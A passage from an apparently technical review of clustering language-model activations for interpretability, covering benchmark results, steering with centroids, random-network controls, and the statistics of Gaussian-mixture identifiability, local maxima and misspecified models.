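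These scores show that unlabelled regions match concepts that people find natural. But a bag-of-words classifier, which counts the words in a text and never sees the model's activations, scored 0.931. This baseline had the advantage of being trained separately for each concept on labelled examples, while the regions used labels only for selection. Still, because word counts nearly solve the benchmark, it can't show whether a region reflects a concept that the model has computed or a set of typical words that can still be detected in its activations.

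The choice of detector also matters. An earlier version of the paper has much lower scores for the same numbers of regions, at best 0.810 with 226 regions and 0.881 with 5,796. The gain since then probably comes from a better way of choosing or scoring regions, not from a better partition. In the earlier version, a text's score depended on how similar its activations were to the region's exemplar or mean direction, and not directly on the region's border. A second partition with different borders and a similar exemplar would therefore have done equally well.

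The region labels also keep much, but not all, of the information that linear classifiers need to predict properties of a text such as its topic or sentiment. Rumbelow trained classifiers whose only inputs were the fractions of a text's tokens that fell in each region. With 203 regions, they reached 78.6% accuracy, compared with 95.9% from the full activations. With 20,295 regions, they reached 90.5% of the full activations' accuracy.

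Some features may never get a cluster of their own. Rumbelow gives the example of a colour word whose activation combines a strong feature for the colour, a weaker one for the language and a still weaker one for the word's grammatical role. Coarse regions would group the word by colour. Finer regions would split each colour group by language and then by grammatical role, so no region would contain everything French. A readable cluster can therefore reflect real structure even if the clustering as a whole misses a feature that the network uses everywhere.

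Rumbelow's most convincing test had a known answer. It used 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to play a game of giving hints about a secret word without saying it. Rumbelow clustered activations from transcripts of these games, using only the fixed formatting tokens at the start of each model turn. The candidate regions were those that contained activations from the trained version but none from the original model reading the same transcripts. In 17 of the 21 cases, the secret word was among the four vocabulary tokens closest to a candidate region's mean, and in 12 it was the closest. In two more cases, regions corresponded to recognisably related words.

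The original model read the same hints, so the hints alone don't easily explain these regions. Selecting the candidates also didn't require knowing the secret word. The test didn't need a unique partition, since one informative region was enough. But it counted a success if any candidate region had the word, so someone who didn't know the word would still have had to work out which candidate to believe.

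### Interventions on causal variables

A classifier can find information that the network itself ignores, so Shafran and colleagues used two tasks from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The goal in each is to find the part of an activation that carries a particular variable and to change the model's answer by changing that part. The RAVEL task uses facts about places. Transplanting the "continent" part of Tokyo's activation into a prompt about Paris should make the model place Paris in Asia but still give French as its language. In the multiple-choice task, MCQA, the variable is the position of the right answer among the options.

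For the benchmark, Shafran and colleagues fitted small MFAs to its training prompts instead of using the large mixtures fitted to The Pile. These MFAs had 25 or 50 components for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA. A supervised procedure then learned a mask that selected the centroids and local coordinates carrying the variable. Shafran and colleagues took the comparison scores from the benchmark's paper, including those for principal component analysis (PCA), which describes all activations with one set of directions.

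Two ablations, each removing part of the method, are needed to interpret the results. The first let the mask select only centroids. The second replaced the whole mixture with a single factor analyzer, which had the same number of loadings as each MFA component but no partition.

| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | MFA, centroids only | Single factor analyzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | same as MFA |
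| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | same as MFA |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | same as MFA |
| Gemma, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 35.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | not tested | same as MFA |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | not tested | same as MFA |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | not tested | same as MFA |
| Llama, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | not tested | 34.8 |

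On RAVEL, the MFA beat the SAE by 4 to 14 points. It even beat the supervised method DAS on the continent variable, by 85.7 to 84.2 in Gemma. But the single factor analyzer did as well as the mixture, so dividing the activations into regions contributed nothing to the score. In Gemma, centroids without loadings were also enough. Apparently either a set of regions or a single subspace can capture the information the task requires. RAVEL is therefore good evidence that the factor-analysis approach can find variables the network uses, but it doesn't test whether the clusters are meaningful.

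MCQA looks like much better evidence for the mixture, although the single factor analyzer may have done poorly there because it had too few directions rather than because it lacked regions. Accuracy fell to about 35% in both models with a single factor analyzer, and to 39% in Gemma with centroids alone. Shafran and colleagues conclude that harder variables require local structure. This is plausible, but a mixture of 250 components with 50 loadings each has 12,500 loadings, while the single factor analyzer had only 50.

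PCA's scores make this alternative more likely. PCA doesn't use regions, but it scored 77.9% in Gemma, 2.3 points below the MFA, and beat the MFA by 3.8 points in Llama, so a global set of directions can evidently encode the answer's position. A fairer ablation would give the single factor analyzer as many directions as it can use, or keep the mixture's size and assign the training activations to components at random. DAS scored about 92% on MCQA in both models, higher than all of these methods, so none of them found the whole variable.

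Rumbelow tested a general-purpose partition of 203 regions, built from The Pile, on a different implementation of RAVEL, and it did poorly. Each activation was edited through a single exemplar or mean direction, and the score for changing the intended attribute was 0.05 or 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the success of small mixtures fitted to the task's own prompts doesn't carry over to every clustering of general text.

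### Steering towards a centroid

Steering means changing an activation while the model writes, in order to bring out a chosen concept. To steer with a region, Shafran and colleagues moved the activation part of the way to its centroid:

$$x' = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the new activation lies halfway between the original and the centroid. They applied this to the prompt "I think that" for 250 randomly chosen centroids in each setting, sampling eight continuations at each of a range of strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on fluency and on how well it expressed the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best strength, so it is zero if either rating is zero.

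On Gemma, the median score for MFA centroids was about twice that for SAE features. On Llama it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. The centroids also beat a supervised method that adds the average difference in activations between texts with and without a concept. Telling the model in the prompt what to discuss worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

The mixtures' advantage over the SAE came from expressing the concept. At Gemma's later layer, their average fluency was lower, between 0.85 and 0.90 against 1.00 for the SAE. The concepts also differed between methods, since the centroids' labels came from their most typical contexts and the SAE features' labels were their Neuronpedia descriptions. A centroid for a common topic such as films may be an easier target than a feature for a particular use of punctuation.

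The form of the intervention also mattered. In a smaller trial at the same layer, moving towards the centroid gave an average score of 0.24, against 0.195 for adding an SAE direction. When the researchers added the centroid as a direction instead, its score fell to 0.124. Moving towards a centroid replaces part of the activation with an average of activations from similar contexts, so we would expect the model to continue as though it had read such a context. This is causal evidence only about the average, since the cluster's border could move considerably without changing the average much.

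Steering worked about equally well with mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 components, even though they divide the same activations very differently. Successful steering therefore can't show which of the three partitions is right.

The k-means experiment on Qwen included a related intervention, which replaced the activation at a prompt's last token with one in the direction of a cluster's centroid. With the centroid for sentence-final full stops, the model began its continuation with a capital letter, even though the prompt had stopped mid-sentence. With the centroid for the word "org" in Java code, it continued with package names that begin with "org". Both effects are clear, but the author gives only these two examples and reports no success rate across all the clusters.

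Levinson's results on clusters of SAE directions show why steering needs a control. Levinson steered activations towards particular points in the geometry of each cluster. All eight real clusters that qualified for the test had positive scores, but most scored in a similar range to the null clusters used as controls (0.150 to 0.358). Only one of the eight also had a significant result on a separate test of its geometry. Steering towards an MFA centroid needs a comparable check. For the narrow region that holds the word "developing", for instance, researchers could steer with the average of randomly chosen activations at that word. If this worked as well, the clustering would have added nothing beyond selecting activations by word.

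### Networks that have learned nothing

A stricter control is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its state before training and with two scrambled copies. In one copy, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance as the originals. In the other, they replaced everything except the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output. As a control that should fail, they also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

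They trained an SAE on each version and had a language model write descriptions of 100 features per SAE. They scored each description by how well the language model could use it to tell which highlighted tokens really activated the feature. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, while the noise control stayed close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models than in the larger ones.

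Heap and colleagues don't conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks. They also measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models this variety increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In random networks, features mostly continued to activate on only one token or a few. The readability score didn't capture this difference, because a description like "the word 'in'" is easy to write and check. Text is already structured before a network processes it, and random layers seem to preserve much of that structure.

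The same problem probably affects clusters. In a random network with fixed embeddings, activations at the same word still share a component, so k-means or an MFA might easily group them into one region. A reader would find the region clear, and a judge would easily distinguish it from a decoy set of 20 unrelated snippets. The 97% score on Qwen could then reflect little more than repeated words. Neither that experiment nor the tests of Shafran and colleagues included a random network.

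To run the control on an MFA, a researcher would fit it to the random network's activations with the same text, layer, number of components and initialisation, then label the regions in the same way. Both kinds of scrambled network would be useful. Keeping the trained embeddings leaves related words close together, so some thematic regions might survive even with random later layers. Randomising the embeddings as well would remove that source of meaning. The researcher would then compare the trained and random networks on specific properties, such as the share of broad regions or the variety of tokens in each region. If Llama's broad regions disappeared in both random versions, that would be good evidence that training had produced them. Narrow regions would need other evidence, such as loadings that separate uses of a word in a way that a random network's loadings do not.

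Steering experiments have to compare clusters within the trained model, as Levinson did. A random network would not be a useful control, because its output is meaningless with or without intervention.

Researchers can also randomise the method instead of the network. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs with some components frozen at random values during training. These SAEs performed about as well as fully trained ones on all four kinds of evaluation, including interpretability, and some of their features captured abstract concepts. The equivalent for clustering would be to choose random activations as centres and never move them. Exemplar Partitioning comes close, since it never adjusts an exemplar after choosing it, and it still reached 0.937 on AxBench. Detecting concepts may therefore depend more on having enough reference points, spread widely over the activations,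 than on where an optimised mixture would put its borders.

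## Why one dataset supports many high-likelihood mixtures

Running the same fitting procedure twice on the same activations with different seeds usually produces different parameters. Some of these differences only change how the clusters are numbered, but others change which activations are grouped together.

### Renaming the components

The components of a mixture have no natural order. A mixture with weight 0.4 at mean 1 and weight 0.6 at mean 2 has the same density whichever component is listed first. $K$ components can be ordered in $K!$ ways, so every fit belongs to a family of $K!$ fits with the same density, likelihood and partition. Statisticians call this label switching. For 1,000 components, $K!$ has 2,568 digits.

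Renumbering the clusters doesn't affect interpretation, since each cluster keeps the same members. It causes trouble only when combining several fits component by component. O'Hagan and White (2015), in *Improved model-based clustering performance using Bayesian initialization averaging*, averaged the responsibilities from many short runs to get a good starting point for EM. They had to match the labels first, because otherwise the average would assign every point about equally to every cluster.

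If the component means are single numbers, sorting the components by mean removes the duplicates. A case study from the Bayesian statistics software project Stan proves that this leaves unchanged every conclusion that doesn't depend on the labels. Activations are vectors, though, and have no such order. *Empirical identifiability in finite mixture models* (Kim and Lindsay, 2014) shows that no equally simple rule works for multivariate components, so researchers have to match components between fits by comparing their means or members.

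### A likelihood with no upper limit

The likelihood of an unrestricted mixture has no maximum at all. To see why, centre one component on a single activation $x_1$ with covariance $\sigma^2 I$, and let a second component be any broad Gaussian. In $d$ dimensions,

$$p(x_1) \ge \pi_1\,(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-d/2} \to \infty \quad \text{as } \sigma \to 0$$

$$p(x_i) \ge \pi_2\,\mathcal{N}(x_i \mid \mu_2, \Sigma_2) > 0 \quad \text{for every other } i$$

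The second bound doesn't involve $\sigma$, so the likelihood, which is the product over all activations, grows without limit. *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* proves this for every dataset. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) explains that this happens even if the component flattens in only one direction, as long as its mean lines up with a data point along that direction.

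Log-likelihoods are measured in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so each halving of $\sigma$ adds $2{,}304 \times \log 2$, or about 1,597 nats, to the total log-likelihood. Averaged over 100 million activations, this is 0.000016 nats per activation. A collapsed component would therefore be hard to detect from the average log-likelihood.

Fitting therefore can't aim for the highest possible likelihood and instead looks for a good local maximum. Kiefer proved in 1978 that there is one that approaches the true parameters as the data grow. It is hard to tell apart from spurious solutions, in which some components have much smaller variances and weights than the others, and the likelihood is high but the fit is of little use. *Maximum likelihood estimation in constrained parameter spaces for mixtures of factor analyzers* (2013) credits Day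 with noticing in 1969 that any few points that lie close enough together can produce a spurious solution. EM also moves extremely fast towards a complete collapse once the parameters come near it.

Such collapses happen easily with language model activations. In a left-to-right model, the activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so all texts that begin with the same token have the same vector there. A component can shrink onto thousands of these identical points. The resulting cluster would be real and reappear in other fits, but it would be trivial. Researchers can avoid it by dropping first positions and duplicated passages.

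A common remedy is to put a floor under the variances. The widely used library scikit-learn adds $10^{-6}$ to each variance by default. The likelihood then has a maximum, but a spurious solution may still have the highest likelihood. If a typical component has variance 1 in each of 2,304 dimensions, moving one of its activations into a separate component at the variance floor would still add about 17,000 nats to the total log-likelihood.

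Other remedies compare the components with each other. One constraint requires

$$\min_{h \ne j}\ \lambda\!\left(\Sigma_h \Sigma_j^{-1}\right) \ge c$$

where $\lambda$ stands for the eigenvalues of the matrix. With $c = 0.01$, no component may have less than a hundredth of another's variance in any direction. Hennig showed in 2004 that this gives ordinary Gaussian mixtures a well-defined best fit, which approaches the true parameters as the data grow. *Maximum likelihood estimation in constrained parameter spaces* carries the idea over to the MFA. *Consistency for constrained maximum likelihood estimation and clustering* (2023) instead limits the ratio between eigenvalues, and its guarantee extends to data that come from no such mixture. However, the analyst has to choose the limit, and a strict one can exclude real clusters. A region that holds one word may well be far narrower than a region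 for films.

The shared noise covariance in the mixtures of Shafran and colleagues keeps any one component from shrinking onto a point. In principle, a collapse is still possible if the noise variance in one coordinate goes to zero, because one component can then be flat in that coordinate while the others use a loading to cover it. A minimum noise variance would also prevent this.

### Local maxima

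Many local maxima remain after the constraints rule out collapsed components, even when the data are as easy to cluster as possible. Srebro conjectured in 2006 that the likelihood has no bad local maxima given unlimited data from round, well-separated Gaussians of equal weight and known width. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) disproved this with three clusters on a line, two fairly close together and the third far away.

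For example, suppose the true centres are −5, 5 and 100, and each cluster has variance 1 and a third of the data. The likelihood has a local maximum with one component near 0, covering both left-hand clusters, and two components near 100, sharing the third. To reach the correct solution, one of the components near 100 would have to move left. This would at first halve the density at the cluster near 100, which lowers the log-likelihood by $\log 2$ for a third of the points, or 0.23 nats per point averaged over the whole dataset. Neither EM nor gradient ascent in small steps can cross such a dip.

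| Arrangement | Components centred at | Average log-likelihood, widths and weights fixed | Average log-likelihood, widths and weights free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −5, 5, 100 | −2.52 | −2.52 |
| Bad | 0, 100, 100 | −10.62 | −3.14 |

If the two components at 100 cut their cluster in half, the ARI between this partition and the true one is 0.44.

With fixed widths, the gap in likelihood grows with the square of the distance between the left-hand clusters, so the bad maximum can be arbitrarily worse. A large gap makes the mistake easy to notice. In practice, widths and weights are usually free, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The component at 0 can then widen until it covers both clusters, and the gap shrinks from 8.10 nats to 0.62.

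In a large mixture, the same mistake has little effect on the average log-likelihood. Suppose the activations form 1,000 equally common clusters, and one component covers two of them that lie ten standard deviations apart, using a loading to stretch from one to the other. This lowers the log-likelihood by 0.94 nats per activation in those two clusters. They hold only 0.2% of the data, so the average over all activations falls by 0.0019 nats, even though the fit has merged two groups that hardly overlap.

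Jin and colleagues also studied how often random starts fail. They put the true centres in two distant groups, split each group into two smaller ones, and so on. The starting means are randomly chosen data points, so the number in each group varies by chance, and components can't move between groups afterwards. To find every cluster, a run generally needs the right number of starting means in each group at every level. They calculated that the chance of a good start is at most about 1 in 850 with 16 clusters and 1 in 5 million with 32. Gradient ascent fails in the same way as EM.

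They designed this layout to be difficult, and real activations may be much easier to cluster. K-means, when it runs well, also spreads its centres better than a random choice would. But Chen and Xi (2020) point out in *Likelihood Landscape and Local Minima Structures of Gaussian Mixture Models* that k-means has bad optima of a similar form. A mixture that starts from k-means may therefore start in a bad arrangement and stay there.

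Chen and Xi's main result describes what the bad optima look like. If the true clusters are far enough apart, every local optimum is made up of the same few patterns:

- Several fitted components sit on one true cluster.
- One fitted component sits at the average of several true centres and covers all of their clusters.
- A fitted component has almost no data.

A component can also match one true cluster. Two components can't jointly cover two or more clusters. For instance, if the true centres are at $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, a fit can settle with one component at $-\Delta/2$ and two at $\Delta$, but not with two near $-\Delta/2$ and the third at $\Delta$.

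This is fairly good news for interpretability, because a bad fit still gets some clusters right and gets the others wrong in a predictable way. It also suggests using more components than there are clusters. Chen and Xi expect that, with enough spare components, each cluster is likely to get at least one, and the remaining errors are then clusters split between components, which a reader can repair by merging those components. But their theorem assumes known, equal widths and a separation that grows with the seventh power of the number of clusters. No real network with 1,000 clusters would come close to that separation. Chen and Xi also suspect that when clusters overlap, several components can share several clusters, and then no simple merging would recover the groups.

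O'Hagan and White fitted two-component mixtures to eleven body measurements of 202 Australian athletes. Starting from hierarchical clustering, a common method, led to a total log-likelihood of −4,743.6, while their own method regularly reached −4,722.4. The two partitions differ on 14 athletes, or 7%. Random starts rarely found the better solution in 1,000 attempts. Annealing, which flattens the likelihood at first to avoid getting stuck at a lower maximum, gave the same solution all 1,000 times, but its log-likelihood of −4,729.5 was below the best. Agreement between runs therefore does not prove that they have found the highest maximum.

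### When the best fit is unique

Finite Gaussian mixtures are identifiable, which limits the multiplicity. Teicher (1963) and Yakowitz and Spragins (1968) showed that if two such mixtures have the same density, and each has distinct components with positive weights, then they have the same components, apart from the numbering.

Some families of distributions lack this property. An equal mixture of uniform distributions on 0 to 1 and 1 to 2 is a uniform distribution on 0 to 2. Mixing uniform distributions on 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 2, with weights of one quarter and three quarters, gives the same distribution, so no amount of data could show which mixture produced it. Gaussians are different because no Gaussian is a finite mixture of other Gaussians.

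With unlimited data, identifiability makes the best fit unique. Let $p^*$ be the true density. The average log-likelihood of any other density $p$ falls short of the true one's by

$$\int p^*(x)\,\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p(x)}\,dx$$

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two densities are the same. If the data really come from a Gaussian mixture and $K$ is right, the best fit must therefore have the true components. Only the renamed copies tie with it. The local maxima of Jin and colleagues don't contradict this, since they are all worse than the best fit. They make it hard to find, not ambiguous.

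If $K$ is larger than the true number of components, the best-fitting mixture is not unique, even with unlimited data. An extra component can have zero weight and any mean and covariance, or it can duplicate a real component and take any share of its weight, without changing the density. On a finite sample, the two copies will usually differ slightly and split a real cluster at an arbitrary place.

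The theorem also applies only to single Gaussians, not to groups of them. Celeux and colleagues discuss models in which each cluster is itself a small Gaussian mixture. The likelihood depends only on the full list of Gaussians, so it stays the same if two clusters exchange some of theirs. If a concept corresponds to several neighbouring Gaussians, as Shafran and colleagues suggest, the likelihood doesn't determine which ones to group together. Grouping them requires another criterion, such as distance or a shared theme. Nobody has shown that activations come from a Gaussian mixture, so the theorem may not apply to them.

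### How overlap weakens this

Unlimited data can distinguish any two different Gaussian mixtures, but a finite sample may not. Suppose two one-dimensional mixtures have components of variance 1. The first has equal weights on components with means −0.5 and 0.5. The second has weight 0.2 on a component with mean −1 and 0.8 on one with mean 0.25. Both mixtures have the same overall mean and variance, and if the data come from the first, the second's expected log-likelihood is only about 0.002 nats per point lower. But the first splits the data in half at 0, while the second puts only the 9% of points below −1.48 in its smaller cluster. The ARI between the two partitions is about 0.03, close to the 0 expected by chance.

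It would take a few thousand points to tell these two apart reliably. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of Separation in Finite Gaussian Mixtures*, worked out how fast the requirement grows as components move closer together. They measure error by how far one would have to move the weighted means of the fit to turn them into the true ones. The density itself is relatively easy to estimate, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. For the means, the guarantee is weaker by a factor that depends on $\Delta$, the smallest distance between two true means. If all $k$ components lie in one tight group, it is

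$$\Delta^{-(2k-1)}$$

Halving the distances in a group of two makes the error bound 8 times as large, and restoring the original bound takes 64 times as much data. In a group of five, the error bound becomes 512 times as large, and restoring the original bound takes about 262,000 times as much data. These are upper bounds, so a particular fit may have a much smaller error.

If the components form several tight groups with clear gaps between them, the exponent depends only on the number of components in the most crowded group, not on the total. If something similar holds for activations, an isolated region, such as one for closing brackets, may be easy to recover even in a mixture with thousands of components. Recovering the divisions within a dense region for emotions could require far more data than anyone has.

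If the mixture has too many components, the error can shrink as slowly as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of 4. All these results assume that every component has the same known covariance. Fitting a mixture to activations also requires estimating the covariances, which allows more combinations of parameters to fit the data about equally well.

To check a particular dataset, Kim and Lindsay take all the parameter values whose likelihood is close enough to the best to fall within a chosen confidence level. If the data are informative, this set consists of $K!$ separate pieces, one for each numbering of the $K$ components, and any one piece describes the components unambiguously. As the confidence level rises, the pieces grow and eventually merge, or the set includes another local maximum. Kim and Lindsay call the highest level at which the pieces stay separate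 the empirical identifiability.

In one simulation, 40% of the data came from a Gaussian with mean −1 and 60% from one with mean 1, both with variance 1. The empirical identifiability was 98.6% with 500 points but only 50.5% with 100, even though the fit used the correct number of components. For the smaller sample, the usual 95% confidence set included mixtures with only one component, so one could not safely refer to "the first group" and "the second group".

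They also counted local maxima in data with two components and a common covariance, using 50 starts for each of 500 simulated datasets per setting. In two dimensions, about half the datasets or more had at least one secondary maximum, and in five dimensions at least 92% did. These maxima were often harmless, and the separation between components mattered much more than whether other maxima existed. In five dimensions, with 400 points and equally weighted components, the best fit stood out clearly at the 95% level in every dataset when the components were four standard deviations apart, but in none when they were two apart.

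Exact ties occur when two round components of equal weight and fixed width are fitted to 99 points spaced evenly around a circle. The best fit puts the two means on opposite sides of the centre. Rotating it by one ninety-ninth of a circle gives another fit with the same likelihood, so there are at least 99 best fits, each cutting the circle in half along a different line. The partitions from two cuts at right angles have an ARI of about zero, and further optimisation would give no reason to prefer one. The theorem on identifiability doesn't rule out these ties because the points don't come from a mixture of two Gaussians.

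### What "equally likely" means

Exact ties like these are unusual. Researchers who call two fits equally good usually mean that their average log-likelihoods are nearly the same. If the averages differ by 0.001 nats per activation, the total difference over 100 million activations is 100,000 nats, so the better fit has $e^{100{,}000}$ times the likelihood of the other. If one of the two had to be right, a Bayesian who gave them equal prior probability would be practically certain that it was the better fit.

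Tokens in the same text are not independent, so this calculation overstates the evidence. But even if 1,000 activations carried only as much information as one independent observation, the difference would still be 100 nats, which is overwhelming. The more serious problem is that the calculation assumes one of the two mixtures is right. If neither is, a higher likelihood shows only that one density is slightly closer to the data, not that its clusters are better.

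A small dataset can support two different numbers of components about equally well. Celeux and colleagues calculated how probable several standard datasets are under different numbers of components, averaging over the possible parameters. For a set of galaxy velocities, the log probability was −225.9 with both five and six components. For the enzyme measurements, it was −74.2 with three and −74.3 with four.

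With activations, the near-ties come mostly from the fitting procedure. By default, scikit-learn stops EM when a step improves the average log-likelihood by less than 0.001 nats, which is 100,000 nats over the whole dataset. EM might have made many more such improvements, so a fit can stop well short of its own maximum. O'Hagan and White stopped when the relative improvement fell below 0.00001, which was sensible for 202 athletes. In 2,304 dimensions, the average log-likelihood can easily be around −3,000, and the same rule would stop EM once improvements fell below 0.03 nats per activation, or 3 million nats over the whole dataset.

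One fit can therefore be much better than another by a Bayesian calculation even though the fitting procedure does not distinguish between them. For interpretability, the procedure's comparison is the relevant one, because a researcher has only the fits it returns. Running the procedure for longer would settle some near-ties but not those between separate local maxima, since each run would only move closer to its own maximum.

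Comparisons between mixtures of different sizes also have to account for the extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard rule for choosing $K$, in effect subtracts $\tfrac{1}{2}\log n$ nats from the log-likelihood for each parameter, or 9.2 nats with 100 million activations. An additional MFA component for Gemma has about 25,300 parameters, so it has to raise the total log-likelihood by about 233,000 nats, or 0.0023 per activation. If the improvement were only 0.001 per activation, BIC would favor the smaller mixture. However, the usual justification for BIC assumes identifiable parameters, and Celeux and colleagues warn that even with this penalty, BIC tends to choose too many components on real data.

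All of these numbers concern the likelihood of parameters. The probability of a partition is a different quantity. To get it, one averages over all the parameters that could have produced the data, weighted by a prior. If $z$ is a list that gives each activation to a component,

$$p(z \mid x, K) \propto p(x \mid z, K)\; p(z \mid K)$$

There are far too many ways to allocate points to groups to compare them all. Ten points and three groups allow $3^{10}$, or 59,049, allocations, which form 9,842 distinct partitions if we ignore the group numbers. For 100 points and three groups, the number of allocations is about $5 \times 10^{47}$. For 100 million activations and 1,000 components, it is a 1 followed by 300 million zeros.

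With so many possible partitions, even the most probable one is extremely improbable. Suppose that every activation has a responsibility of 0.999 for its own component. With the parameters held fixed, the probability that all 100 million allocations are right is $0.999^{100{,}000{,}000}$, or about $e^{-100{,}050}$. The clustering can still be very stable, because nearly all the probability belongs to partitions that agree with this one on about 99.9% of the activations.

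The number of possible partitions thus does not measure how much they disagree. Celeux and colleagues drew 12,000 samples from a five-component model of the galaxy data and summarised them using three rules, each producing a single partition. The partitions agreed about the galaxies with the lowest and highest velocities, which lie in clearly separate groups, but differed about those in the middle, where the components overlap.

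## When the data are not Gaussian: good fit, poor clusters

The theorem on identifiability applies only to data that come from a Gaussian mixture. For other data, the model is misspecified, and there are no true components to recover. Kasa and Rajan (2023) explain in *Avoiding inferior clusterings with misspecified Gaussian mixture models*, the journal version of their 2020 paper, that with enough data the best fit approaches the mixture with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true density. That mixture gives the best available description of where the points lie. But the divergence doesn't depend on which points belong together, so the closest mixture may still split or merge real groups.

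A Gaussian mixture is very likely a misspecified model of activations. A Gaussian component is a symmetric cloud with an elliptical outline and thin tails, and nothing in a network's training pushes its activations towards that shape. A word with one common use and several rare ones would more plausibly produce a dense core with a long tail on one side. Shafran and colleagues describe their mixtures as covering curved structures with many locally flat pieces. If so, the pieces approximate a shape that need not have boundaries where they meet. The band of radio-receiver activations that HDBSCAN failed to cluster is an extreme example.

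### Simulated groups with the wrong shape

Measuring how poor the clusters are requires data whose true groups are known. Kasa and Rajan used two-dimensional Pinwheel data, which have three curved arms. Each arm starts as a Gaussian cloud at distance 1 from the centre. The generator then rotates each point about the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre, which bends the cloud into an arc. Other settings control the length and thickness of the arms.

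In the larger of two experiments, Kasa and Rajan generated 1,800 Pinwheel datasets of 300 points each, with 36 combinations of length and thickness. As a control, they generated another 1,800 from three-component Gaussian mixtures with varying overlap. They ran EM and gradient descent from 50 random starts, with at most 100 iterations per run, and compared the partitions with the true groups. Averaged over all settings, the ARI for EM was 0.72 on the control data and 0.68 on Pinwheel. For gradient descent, it was 0.24 on the control data and 0.32 on Pinwheel.

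These averages are weak evidence about the effects of misspecification. Gradient descent did worse on the control data, where the model was correct, so 100 iterations were probably too few for it. The ARI for EM on Pinwheel fell from 1.00 with short arms to 0.23 with the longest and thinnest, but long arms also overlap, which would make the groups hard for any method to separate.

The smaller experiment is more informative because it compares different solutions for the same data. Kasa and Rajan ran both methods on one Pinwheel dataset from 100 random starts and sorted the solutions by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the total log-likelihood. All the fits have 17 free parameters, so a lower AIC means a higher likelihood.

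| AIC range | Average AIC | Average ARI | Largest component's weight | EM runs | Gradient descent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 771–773 | 771.9 | 0.625 | 0.477 | 24 | 19 |
| 781–782 | 781.1 | 0.912 | 0.352 | 4 | 3 |
| 786–787 | 786.8 | 0.652 | 0.475 | 16 | 27 |
| 788–850 | 815.0 | 0.806 | 0.403 | 56 | 51 |

(The averages are for gradient descent. Those for EM are nearly the same, except in the last row, where its ARI is 0.840.)

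Both methods reached the same solutions about equally often, so the choice of optimiser doesn't explain the poor clusters. The solutions with the highest likelihood had the lowest ARI. A far better clustering, with an ARI of 0.912, had a total log-likelihood only 4.6 nats lower, or 0.015 nats per point, but few runs found it. The best clustering had an ARI of 0.941 and an AIC of 813.4, so a search by likelihood would have discarded it.

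On this dataset, the common practice of running a fit several times and keeping the result with the highest likelihood makes the clustering worse. In the EM results, a single run has an expected ARI of about 0.76. Ten runs have a 94% chance of including at least one of the most likely solutions, and keeping that solution lowers the ARI to 0.625.

This example is one small two-dimensional dataset, chosen to illustrate the problem. Kasa and Rajan report similar effects in data with up to 100 dimensions, and in Gaussian clusters contaminated with random noise or with points from a heavier-tailed distribution.

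### How inferior clusterings differ from spurious ones

Kasa and Rajan call these solutions inferior clusterings. In these solutions, one component typically becomes very large, and many different initializations lead to them. Spurious solutions, which have collapsed components, are rare and appear only from certain initializations.

On Pinwheel, each arm has a third of the points, but the most likely solution has two narrow components with weights of 0.257 and 0.265 and a wide one with a weight of 0.477. The wide component apparently covers one whole arm and parts of the other two, and those parts contain about 14% of all the points. The determinant of its covariance, which reflects the area of the cloud, is about 600 times that of the smallest component. In the solution with an ARI of 0.912, the largest determinant is about 14 times the smallest. The narrow components probably raise the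 likelihood by closely fitting the dense, fairly straight part of an arm, while the wide one covers the bent ends with a modest loss of likelihood.

A lower bound on the variances is a poor way to rule out the inferior solution here, because no component has collapsed. The smallest covariance determinant is 0.0002 in the inferior solution and 0.0007 in the good one, so a bound that excluded the inferior solution could easily distort the good one. More random starts would not help either. Kasa and Rajan instead penalise differences between pairs of components.

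They also offer a theoretical argument that misspecification makes the fitted components unequal. Kasa and Rajan consider data from two Gaussians of equal width, centred at $-\mu$ and $\mu$, plus a third at $\mu$ that is $b$ times as wide. They fit only two components, with means $\bar\mu_1, \bar\mu_2$, standard deviations $\bar\sigma_1, \bar\sigma_2$ and weights $1 - \bar\pi$ and $\bar\pi$, and define an asymmetry coefficient:

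$$\tau = (1-\bar\pi)\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\bar\mu_1}{\sqrt2\,\bar\sigma_1}\right) + \bar\pi\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\bar\mu_2}{\sqrt2\,\bar\sigma_2}\right)$$

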